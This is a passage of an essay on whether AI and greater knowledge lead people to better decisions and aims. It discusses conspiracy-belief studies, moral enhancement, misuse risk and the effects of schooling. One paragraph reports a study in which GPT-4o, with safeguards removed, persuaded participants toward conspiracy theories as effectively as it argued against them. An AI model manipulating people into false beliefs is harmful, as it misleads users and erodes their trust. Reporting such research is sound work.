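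The hidden-payoff result has held up well. Larson and Capra confirmed it in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), using a double-blind design that controlled for other explanations. In *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 56 results from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others, and that the option to avoid it cut altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. The evidence on motives is consistent with people using ignorance as an excuse so they can keep thinking well of themselves.

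This counts against the idea that AI will improve decisions by making answers easier to get, because the answer in these experiments was already free. Yet a majority did look, and people behaved better when the experimenters told them the consequences. An AI that volunteered the consequences might therefore help where one that waited for questions would not, although it might lose users to a more flattering rival. Vu suggests other remedies, such as less moralising and making the ethical option the default, and neither depends on people learning more.

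Many of those who didn't click also made a good decision by their own standards. They wanted $6 without feeling guilty, and they got it at the stranger's expense, so their ignorance is mostly a problem for other people.

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters often have good reason not to learn about politics, which is now called rational ignorance. Suppose that the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and that her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Choosing the better candidate over the worse one is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. She values an evening far more than that, so she watches television instead of reading manifestos. If everyone does the same, they may elect the worse candidate even though nobody was foolish.

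AI could cut the evening to a minute, but a minute is still worth more than a tenth of a cent. Downs's argument works, however, only if the voter counts only her own gains. Suppose 100 million other people would each gain as much as she would from the better candidate, and she values a stranger's gain at a thousandth of her own. Her choice is then worth about $100 to her, and the evening looks like a reasonable use of her time. Information that takes less time to get could matter a lot for public-spirited voters like her, and for people who just enjoy politics.

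Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks Downs was too kind to voters. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argues that voters' mistakes don't cancel out, because the public's views on economics differ from economists' in consistent directions. The public is far more suspicious of foreign trade, for example. If voters were merely ignorant, their mistakes would go in all directions, and the informed minority would largely decide the result. Caplan's explanation is that some false beliefs are pleasant and a voter loses almost nothing by keeping them. A shopkeeper who wrongly believes his business can't fail may lose his savings, but he can vote all his life on the false belief that tariffs make everyone richer and never notice a loss.

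Kahan and colleagues argue similarly that one citizen's mistaken view of climate change has no effect on the climate, but he may lose the trust of the people around him, or even his job, if his view offends them. Making facts easier to get doesn't change those incentives, which may be one reason why trials that give voters facts about their politicians have mostly changed few votes. But Caplan himself found that better-educated Americans think more like economists, so learning seems to shift even beliefs that people can get wrong without suffering for it.

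### Putting the facts together badly

People who know the facts, want the truth and intend to act on it can still reach the wrong conclusion. Hospitals offer good evidence of this, because doctors have the knowledge and usually want to get the answer right. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, a 2005 paper by Mark Graber and colleagues, examined 100 diagnostic errors. According to The Hospitalist, 90 of them involved injury to the patient, and 33 patients died.

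Graber and colleagues judged seven of the errors to be nobody's fault. In the other 93 cases, they counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. Problems with the organisation, such as inefficient procedures and poor communication, contributed to 65 of the errors, and problems with the doctor's thinking contributed to 74. All 93 cases had at least one of these two kinds of problem, so 46 must have had both.

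The doctors rarely lacked knowledge. Inadequate knowledge or skill accounted for 11 of the 320 failures of thinking, or about 3%. Another 45 were failures to gather the right data, and the remaining 264 were failures to make proper sense of it. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. For example, a doctor who hears that the woman with the tight chest moved house yesterday might decide that she has strained a muscle and never check her heart, even though he knows the signs of a heart attack.

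The 3% may not apply beyond doctors, who spend years acquiring the knowledge in question and so will seldom err for lack of it. Patients deciding whether to see a doctor at all must err through ignorance far more often. The reviewers also knew what each patient turned out to have, so they were open to the same bias as Baron and Hershey's students. They may have classed some diagnoses as premature closure that were reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong.

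These errors are also weaker evidence against LeCun than smoking or wilful ignorance, because he blames lack of intelligence as well as lack of knowledge, and premature closure is a failure of reasoning. An AI that listed four other possible causes of a tight chest would tell the doctor nothing new, but it might stop him from settling on a diagnosis too soon. The organisational problems are harder for an adviser to fix. If a laboratory mislays a test result, the doctor will be working from an incomplete file even if the AI has improved his reasoning.

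### Facts that changed minds

If people hold a belief because they want to, facts shouldn't shift it much. Psychologists long considered conspiracy theories a clear example, reasoning that they satisfy a need to feel in control, certain or special. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had been too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal doesn't address the evidence that convinced them.

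The researchers asked American participants to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, summarised the theory, and each participant rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The participants then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to hear arguments against the theory, aimed at the reasons they had given, or to discuss something neutral.

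In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory, and in the second by 12.3 points more. In both, the people who heard the counterarguments lost about a fifth of their initial belief. Belief among participants in the first experiment had not recovered after ten days or after two months. The conversations reduced belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election by 10.6 points and in theories about Covid-19 by 11.8 points. The effect was smaller, but still 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to the NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*.

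Those are the figures as first published, but in 2026 the journal *Science* formally warned readers about problems in the data behind them. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September cover 2,044 believers and still show a drop of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

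AI conversations seem to reduce belief in conspiracies mainly through the facts they present. In two further experiments with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI still reduced belief when they warned participants that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or arguments. It also doesn't depend on people especially trusting machines, since Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that it is just as strong when people take the AI for a human.

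Facts also have to address the person's own reasons for a belief. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI lowered participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, while a static list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1 point. After the Trump shooting, when little was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking people what evidence would change their minds. Those conversations worked about as well, even though they seem closer to help with reasoning than to new knowledge.

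Conversations with AI have changed even beliefs tied to identity and prejudice. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The conversations substantially reduced their belief in it, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. A different team gave some of 4,293 registered voters a short AI-written article about an election rumour before they read a persuasive piece promoting it (WashU, 2026). The AI-written article left them 0.55 points less confident in the rumour on a 10-point scale, though the effect had shrunk a week later.

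These results make it hard to maintain that people believe conspiracy theories only because they want to. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies these beliefs, still thinks the old explanation holds. He told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that the longings behind the beliefs remain and that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. He is right that most still believed, since only 27% of those who heard the counterarguments in the first 2024 experiment dropped below the midpoint of the scale. But participants gave up a fifth of their confidence in eight minutes, so their motives are a weaker obstacle to changing their minds than psychologists had supposed.

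Getting people into the conversation may be harder. In a commentary on the original study, Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon wrote that the main limitation was getting entrenched believers to engage with such an AI at all. The study's participants had signed up for a survey. Someone who won't click a button to see what a stranger will be paid is unlikely to seek out an AI that argues with them. Changing a belief also may not change conduct. The conversations about Kirk had no effect on support for political violence, although few participants supported it to begin with.

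The same openness to argument can lead people away from the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. Participants rated the version that argued for the conspiracy more highly, and it increased their trust in AI more.

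## The case that knowledge serves harmful aims as well as good ones

Even if AI overcame all these obstacles, so that people learned the facts, faced them and acted on them, they would still act for their own purposes, and some people's purposes are bad. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reasoning alone can't correct bad purposes. He thought that only desires, which he called passions, move people to act. People use reason to learn what is true, including what causes what, and so to find ways to get what they want. A thirsty man can use reason to find a well, but reasoning can't make him thirsty. On Hume's view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't making an error of reasoning.

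Hume allowed that reason can change a desire indirectly, by correcting a false belief that the desire depends on. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once he is convinced that it isn't. But a man who wants his rival's death for its own sake may have made no mistake that a fact could correct, and studying chemistry will make him better at poisoning.

It follows that a more capable person is more effective at getting whatever he or she wants, but we can't infer from this what capable people want. Reading about the lives of strangers may well lead someone to care about them. Hume thought sympathy was a natural part of human psychology, and denied only that knowledge guarantees it.

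Even without a guarantee, making everyone more effective could be good on balance. If 99 people each do 1 unit of good a year and one person does 10 units of harm, the net gain is 89. If AI doubles what each of them can do, the gain rises to 178. LeCun's optimism roughly follows this argument. The argument fails if one person can do more harm than all the others can make up for, or harm that nobody can undo.

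### A few people with better tools

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that technology was bringing us to that point. They were writing about cognitive enhancement, which means any intervention that raises thinking ability, from schooling to drugs to software. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims that make up their argument. In outline:

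1. Doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals gain the means to harm millions, for example with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. Only a tiny fraction of people may want to do such a thing, but in a population as large as ours there will be some, unless moral enhancement is widespread.
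4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement aggravates this until effective moral enhancement arrives.

Moral enhancement means any intervention meant to improve people's motives or their treatment of others. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that parents and schools can't supply enough of it. For most of our history, people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only their immediate surroundings. We still have the moral psychology that suited those conditions, even though we now have weapons that could end life on Earth. Persson and Savulescu regard altruism and a sense of justice as the core of morality and think both have a biological basis, so they want urgent research into drugs or genetic treatments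 that would strengthen them. They think there are strong reasons to make such treatments compulsory if safe ones are ever developed.

An example with invented numbers shows why the third claim matters. Suppose a billion people use an AI, and one in a million, or 1,000 in total, are willing to commit mass murder. Suppose each of them independently has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, even though 999,999 in every million users are harmless.

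| Willing people | Each one's yearly chance of success | Chance of at least one success in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The risk depends roughly on the number of willing people multiplied by each one's chance of succeeding. An AI that raised each one's chance from 0.001% to 0.1% would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 63% without giving anyone a worse motive. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a published recipe would help many attackers at once and a good vaccine would thwart many. That changes the percentages, but a very small part of a large population can still endanger the rest.

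By the table's figures, Persson and Savulescu's treatment would have to reform nearly all of the willing to make the risk small. Reforming half of them would reduce the risk only to 39%, and getting it down to 1% would require reforming 990 of the 1,000. Harris makes a similar objection: if one malevolent person is enough, a treatment that reduces malevolence can't eliminate the danger. *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015) reproduces a 2013 exchange in which an audience member suggested that the people who volunteered for the treatment would be those already reluctant to do wrong. Savulescu conceded that it would never reach everyone and could only change the odds.

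### Is harm easier than help?

Harris calls the first claim totally implausible. Persson and Savulescu had noted that the gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a couple of minutes in 2007, and argued that people can almost never save that many lives as quickly. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 helped overpower a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people. Anyone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save as many. Once a vaccine exists, giving it takes about as long as firing a bullet, and if it wipes out a disease, it goes on saving lives every year.

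Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those people only because somebody else was trying to kill them. Most drivers could plough into a crowd any day, but few people ever have the chance to rescue one. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if any one card is removed. A lifeguard who saves a swimmer today provides only one of the countless things the swimmer needs to be alive next year, but a murderer needs to take away just one. At the extreme, somebody might cause what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, making worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever, but nobody could guarantee that such life will continue for ever.

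Persson and Savulescu seem right that chances to kill are more common than chances to rescue. But hardly anyone takes the chances to kill, and organised people can do an enormous amount of good. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization's intensified campaign eradicated it in about ten years. Persson and Savulescu respond that terrorists who released a modified strain in every major airport could kill as many people much faster. A society can recover from a shooting and learn to prevent the next one, so Harris's optimism may be justified for harms of that kind. Persson and Savulescu's argument is much stronger for harms that are too fast to stop or too complete to recover from.

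### Would clearer thinking make people better?

Harris also disputes the sharp distinction between making people cleverer and making them good, because he thinks bad conduct often comes from bad thinking. Racists usually hold beliefs about the people they dislike, and evidence can show that those beliefs are false. This kind of prejudice resembles Hume's example of longing for a fruit, a desire that ends when we learn the fruit tastes bad. Harris says education, knowledge, public disapproval and the law have dramatically reduced racism over the past hundred years without drugs. The AI conversations that made some people less hostile to Jews give his view some support.

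He also worries that a drug would be too crude. Someone with no capacity for strong aversion wouldn't hate other races, but might not be appalled by a torturer either. And he thinks goodness has to be a choice, so people must remain "free to fall", a phrase he borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Persson and Savulescu answer that kind people are no less free than cruel ones, so making someone kinder needn't take away their freedom.

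Harris's best argument for cleverness may be that people can cause disasters without meaning to. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. A careless scientist could release a virus just as a terrorist could, and making her kinder would not make her check the seals. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say they argued only that moral enhancement is necessary for safety, not that it is enough.

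Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, are less hopeful than Harris about racism. They agree that education helps, but think xenophobia survives the discovery that racism is false and can flare up when conditions worsen, as they believe it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They say Harris sounds like Socrates, as if knowing what is right were enough to make people do it, though Harris himself admits that people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should. They think people with weak wills need stronger motives. People at the psychopathic end of the spectrum may know perfectly well that they ought to help and feel no sympathy at all, so an AI that described a victim's suffering to them in more detail would not make them more likely to help.

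A stronger motive to do what you think is right can make things worse, though. In a passage quoted in *Rage against the authority machines*, Persson and Savulescu define a moral enhancer as something that makes you more disposed to try to do what you think you ought to do. But some terrorists think they ought to kill people. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, therefore distinguishes improving morality from making people more motivated to be moral. Persson and Savulescu also want people to have more sympathy, which might restrain a fanatic, but they grant that without sound judgement, sympathy often misleads us because it favours the suffering in front of us. The two sides seem to be describing different people. Harris's remedy suits a fanatic who believes a lie, while the psychopath needs something that teaching or conversation is unlikely to provide.

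Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that nobody can cleanly aim at cognitive enhancement without also aiming at moral enhancement, or the reverse. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make daily decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but nobody would say his mind is flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think a wicked person can't have it. So anyone trying to improve a person's mind properly is also trying to make that person morally better.

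They think the connection also runs the other way, so that improving emotions such as gratitude and anger means improving judgement. To be grateful is, at least partly, to judge that someone has done you a favour, and to be angry is to judge that someone has wronged you. The stimulant Ritalin illustrates the overlap. In the 2013 debate, Savulescu cited it as a moral enhancer because it helps impulsive children control themselves, while Harris said it mattered more to him as a cognitive enhancer because it helps the same children learn.

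This argument is persuasive about the meaning of words like "enhancement" and "flourishing", but it offers little protection from someone who wants to kill. If wisdom excludes wickedness by definition, a virologist who plans to kill millions isn't wise, but he is just as dangerous whether or not we call him wise. An AI could teach him more virology without making him any wiser. Carter and Gordon accept that people can know what is right and not do it, and they don't claim that cognitive enhancement is enough to make people good. Persson and Savulescu's 2016 paper doesn't address them directly, but it agrees that moral motivation depends on reasoning, while treating the two as separate because a person can have one and lack the other.

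Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful. They would drop the two labels and ask what each enhancement is likely to do, including whether it will lead people to treat one another better and whether it makes destructive technology easier to create or use. An AI that explains a neighbour's side of a quarrel and one that explains how to make a virus spread through the air both add to someone's knowledge, but the first is likely to help people treat one another better, while the second makes destructive technology easier to create.

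### The cost of waiting

Harris objects to slowing the growth of knowledge until people are morally better, even if that may seem safer when knowledge can help bad people do harm. He argues that delay kills people too, because people die every day of diseases that faster science might have prevented. They would keep dying while everyone waited for a moral treatment that may never exist. Such a treatment also couldn't protect people from natural threats such as an asteroid.

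Fenton adds, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, that holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back a treatment for selfishness. Persson and Savulescu admit that such a drug or genetic treatment would take major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement would help produce. Fenton describes this as being damned if you do and damned if you don't, although she thinks the way out is to recognise how large the benefits of science are.

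Persson and Savulescu say they never proposed a halt. They had said that progress made things worse "in one respect", but left open whether it was bad overall, and they thought it would be incoherent to stop the research that moral enhancement needs. Their critics had some excuse for reading them otherwise, because the pair also wrote in 2008 that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. They have since gone further, speculating that technological progress became bad overall about half a century ago, when it gave us the means of Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until we can handle those means responsibly.

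Persson and Savulescu's remaining disagreement with Fenton is mostly about risk. They said it would be almost crazy to enter a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount. They compared this to the advance of science, which they thought would slightly improve an already high quality of life at a slightly greater risk of death. Fenton replies that the benefit is small only for people who are already comfortable. A cure for a disabling disease or a crop that survives drought would transform the lives of many others.

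Under the usual rule of multiplying value by probability, whether a risk is worth taking depends on the size of the possible gain. If "everything" is worth 1,000, a 1% chance of losing it is an average loss of 10, and a 2% chance of a gain makes up for that only if the gain is at least 500. Persson and Savulescu hold that humanity's survival may be a reason to forgo cognitive enhancement even if its expected benefits exceed its expected losses, and in a later reply to Fenton they defended giving special weight to even very slight risks of catastrophe. Fenton had already argued that climate change may itself threaten our survival and that cleverer scientists might be the ones to solve it. If pursuing enhancement and forgoing it both put survival at risk, giving survival special weight doesn't settle which to choose.

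In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese try to keep cognitive enhancement from serving harmful aims by controlling who gets it first. They would initially give new cognitive enhancers only to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept the moral kind first. The plan relies on picking trustworthy researchers and keeping the enhancers away from everyone else. Even if the plan could work for drugs and implants, it comes too late for AI chatbots, which are already available to the public.

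### Good AI against bad AI

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun agreed that bad people will do bad things with AI, but said they won't have better technology than good people have. "It's going to be my good AI against your bad AI," he said. This answer doesn't involve changing anyone's motives or restricting who has the tools. He also said that many people fear an AI catastrophe because they don't believe people are fundamentally good, or don't trust institutions to make them behave.

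LeCun's main example is propaganda. Suppose a hostile government builds an AI to talk to every American and persuade them to vote for its favourite. LeCun expects that by then people will deal with the digital world through their own AI assistants, at least as clever as the attacker's, which will filter out its messages as spam before their owners see them. He thinks history generally works this way, with each advance meeting a countermeasure elsewhere. When Fridman raised nuclear weapons, where it mattered greatly who got them first, LeCun rejected the comparison. He expects AI to improve gradually and each breakthrough to spread fast, and he noted that others had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, within three months.

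Giving defenders the same technology as attackers protects people only if defending isn't much harder than attacking. Spam is a favourable case for LeCun's argument because the filter stands between the sender and the victim, it is easy to update, and one message that slips through does little damage. An engineered disease would be a much less favourable case. The attacker has to make and release one strain, while the defenders have to notice it, design, test and manufacture a vaccine, and get it to billions of people. Most of that work is slow even if their AI is as good as the attacker's.

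The history of Ebola partly supports LeCun's rule but also shows its limits. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu used the virus as an example of a threat that defenders couldn't block, because the vaccine they knew of had worked only in monkeys, and only within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved an Ebola vaccine for people in 2019, but by then an epidemic in West Africa had killed more than 11,000 people. A late countermeasure is much better than none, but LeCun's rule depends on countermeasures arriving in time.

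In an invented example, 1,000 people are willing to cause harm, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The yearly risk that at least one succeeds is then about 63%. If AI triples that 0.1% chance but better defences halve it, each person's chance becomes 0.15% and the yearly risk rises to about 78%. If the defences instead cut the tripled chance to a tenth, each person's chance becomes 0.03% and the yearly risk falls to about 26%. The risk could rise or fall even if people with good and bad aims had the same AI.

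Having more good people than bad helps when many people can share the defensive work, as when thousands of programmers look for flaws in the same software. It helps much less when a single successful attack is enough to cause the harm. Releasing AI openly, as LeCun wants, would make it available to both groups. He doubts that this would help would-be weapon-makers much, since building a weapon takes more than instructions. Researchers can test that claim in misuse trials.

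The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the worst case for LeCun's view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thinks we haven't drawn one yet largely because of luck. Making a nuclear bomb turned out to require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

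In that world, giving good people the same technology wouldn't help, because a second bomb can't protect a city from the first. Threatening to retaliate would deter most people, but not the few who are willing to die. Bostrom calls those few the apocalyptic residual, the same tiny minority that worries Persson and Savulescu. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. He doesn't claim to know this is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident it is false. He considers changing people's motives, but the change would have to be extraordinarily thorough, for the reason the table shows. He thinks intense surveillance might work better, although he recognises that a despot could abuse it.

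Which of these worlds we live in is an empirical question. The answer depends partly on whether people who know and understand more tend to have better aims, since that would reduce the number willing to do harm. Studies of crime and cooperation offer evidence on this. The answer also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because that determines whether each attacker becomes more or less likely to succeed.

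## Whether intelligence and schooling improve people's choices

Marc Andreessen's case for AI relies on research linking intelligence to better results in life. In his a16z essay, he calls that link the "most validated core conclusion of social science" and lists health, longevity and financial decisions among the benefits.

The correlations are real, but some are much weaker than his list implies. In 2007, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled the research and found that intelligence scores correlated at more than 0.5 with years of education but only about 0.2 with income, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. At 0.2, someone who outscores 84% of the population will on average out-earn about 58% of it. The link with longevity is stronger. In 2011, Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies of more than a million people and found that those who scored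 15 IQ points higher early in life were 24% less likely to die during the studies. In a later study of Scottish children tested at age 11, a 15-point advantage was associated with a 25% lower risk of dying of coronary heart disease by age 79.

None of this shows what raising a person's intelligence would do. A healthy child with prosperous parents may both score well and live long because of the parents. Universities and employers also select people partly by ability, so some of the reward for ability comes from outranking others. If every child in Scotland had gained 15 points, the medical schools would still have had the same number of places. And a good surgeon earns a lot because she operates well, which needn't mean she makes better choices about her pension or marriage than a hospital porter does.

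### How much school adds

Andreessen's argument needs evidence about people whose intelligence went up. School is the best-studied way of raising it. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Since clever children tend to stay in school longer anyway, they accepted only studies that used one of three methods to deal with that:

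| Method | Gain in IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had the same score when young but then had more or less schooling | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a law made children stay longer | 2.1 |
| Compare children just either side of the birthday cut-off for starting school | 5.2 |

The last figure is probably too high for present purposes. The children in those studies were about 10 years old, many of the tests covered what they had just learned in class, and nobody checked whether the gains lasted until adulthood. In the other two groups of studies, gains were still detectable in people over 70. So a year of school seems to add a lasting IQ point or two, which is impressive given that school wasn't designed to raise IQ. It's less clear whether schooling raises general ability or a collection of narrower skills, because most of the studies measured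 scores on particular tests.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether those extra points benefit the person who gains them. A rough comparison of death rates suggests that points gained at school protect people less than the correlation with intelligence implies. If 15 points cut the risk of death by 24% regardless of how a person gained them, 2 points would cut it by nearly 4%, so a year of school should cut it by at least that much. But *Effects of education on adult mortality*, a global meta-analysis, found a risk only 1.9% lower for each year of schooling, and that is a plain association, which includes whatever advantages educated people had to begin with. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different countries and decades.

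### Scoring a choice

Economists can measure how well someone chooses more directly than by income or lifespan, by checking whether the person's choices contradict each other.

Suppose a woman divides money between a red account and a blue one, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. In the first round, a blue dollar costs as much as two red ones, so she can have $10 in red, $5 in blue, or a mixture. She takes $2 in red and $4 in blue. In the second round, the prices are reversed, and she takes $4 in red and $2 in blue.

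Each choice looks reasonable on its own, but no attitude to risk can explain both. In the first round she took $2 in red and $4 in blue when she could have had $6 in red and $2 in blue. The option she turned down is better than the $4 in red and $2 in blue she took in the second round, so she implied that she prefers her first choice to her second. In the second round she could have had $2 in red and $6 in blue, which is better than her first choice. By turning that down, she implied that she prefers her second choice to her first.

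The usual score reflects how much money the contradiction wastes. In each round, the bundle she took in the other round would have cost her only 80% of her budget, so she scores 0.8. A person who never contradicts herself scores 1. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment with 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers, who averaged 0.94 over 22 rounds. A computer choosing at random got above 0.9 only 1.5% of the time.

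A timid person and a gambler can both score 1, as can someone who always puts everything in red because she likes the colour. That fits the definition of decision quality. But the experimenters tell everybody the prices and the odds, so the score measures what people do with facts they already have. If schooling raises the score, that is evidence for the "lack of intelligence" half of LeCun's diagnosis, but very little evidence about the "lack of knowledge" half.

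There is some evidence that the score reflects something useful outside the laboratory. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, found that people who were one standard deviation more consistent had 15–19% more household wealth. But Chen and colleagues found that people who were consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket. They calculated the same kind of score from two years of records showing how much meat and vegetables each of their 1,055 customers bought every month and at what price. Shopping is a noisy test, since a family may buy more pork one month because grandparents came to stay. Yet the result held however they measured consistency, and they suspect that choosing well involves several skills.

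Practice also affects how consistently people choose. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people made the same sort of choices in five rounds of 15, and they were about 25 percentage points more likely to avoid contradicting themselves in the fifth round than in the first. People with better verbal reasoning also did better. A few rounds of practice are very unlikely to have made anyone wiser about life, so a small rise in the score may only mean that people have become more comfortable with this kind of exercise.

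### Malawi and England

Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues tested whether schooling raises the score in Malawi, where secondary schools charge fees and only about a fifth of women in their early twenties had attended one. J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* describes the trial. The researchers randomly chose classrooms in 33 public schools and paid the girls' tuition and fees for a year, plus a small monthly stipend, on condition that they stayed in school. This cost about $70 per girl. Four years later, the researchers followed up 2,812 of the girls who had been in the 9th and 10th grades, including those in the comparison classrooms, and asked them to divide money between uncertain payments, much as in the example above, and between earlier and later ones.

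The 9th graders who had received the money scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group for consistency in choices about risk and 3.1 points higher in choices about time, a gain of about 4% in each. They had also been 8.3 points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass the national exam at the end of 10th grade. Among girls already in 10th grade, the money had little effect on schooling and none on the quality of their choices. Since these older girls also received the money, the cash alone is less likely to explain the 9th graders' improvement.

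But it's unclear exactly what helped the younger girls. The programme kept about one girl in twelve from dropping out. If those girls accounted for the whole gain, each would have had to improve by about 40 points, which is impossible for most people when the average is already around 82 out of 100. So girls who would have stayed in school anyway must have benefited too, perhaps because they missed fewer days or didn't have to worry about next term's fees. J-PAL reports that changes in the girls' measured thinking ability, personality and preferences explained only about a third of the improvement.

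A study in England found the opposite. In 1972 England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for anyone born after 1 September 1957, which created a natural experiment like the American one with birthdays. *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce, 2019) surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of that date and gave them 25 choices about risk, with real money at stake. The people under the new rule had more education, more qualifications and higher incomes, but their decisions were no better.

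The economist Arnold Kling, in *Null Hypothesis watch*, counted this as support for Bryan Caplan's view that schooling mostly works as a signal. On that view, a certificate can raise your pay by showing employers that you were already bright and diligent, even if school taught you little. The English result fits that view, but it would also fit if the extra year had taught people useful skills, such as carpentry or book-keeping, that don't help with dividing money between two accounts.

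The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Malawian girls were short of money for schooling they had already chosen, while the English reform affected teenagers who would otherwise have left at 15. Bored pupils may learn little in an extra compulsory year. The Malawian girls also took the test four years later, while the English took it well into middle age, by which time decades of everyday financial decisions might have taught the early leavers what they had missed. The first years of secondary school may also matter more than the last compulsory one.

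The English comparison could also have missed a small effect. The 1972 reform added only about 0.35 years of schooling per person, because most pupils already stayed until 16. If a full extra year improved the score by 3 points, the gap between the two groups would be about 1 point, which is easy to miss in a sample of 2,700 people. Schooling probably can make choices more consistent where pupils want it and few people get it, but there is no good evidence that adding a compulsory year does so in a rich country.

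### Health

Knowledge would seem to help most clearly with health, since everyone wants to avoid an early death and schools can teach people how. At 25, Americans who studied beyond a first degree can expect to live up to seven years longer than those without a degree. *The Effect of Education on Health and Mortality* (Galama, Lleras-Muney and van Kippersluis, 2018) reviewed research on how much of this gap education causes.

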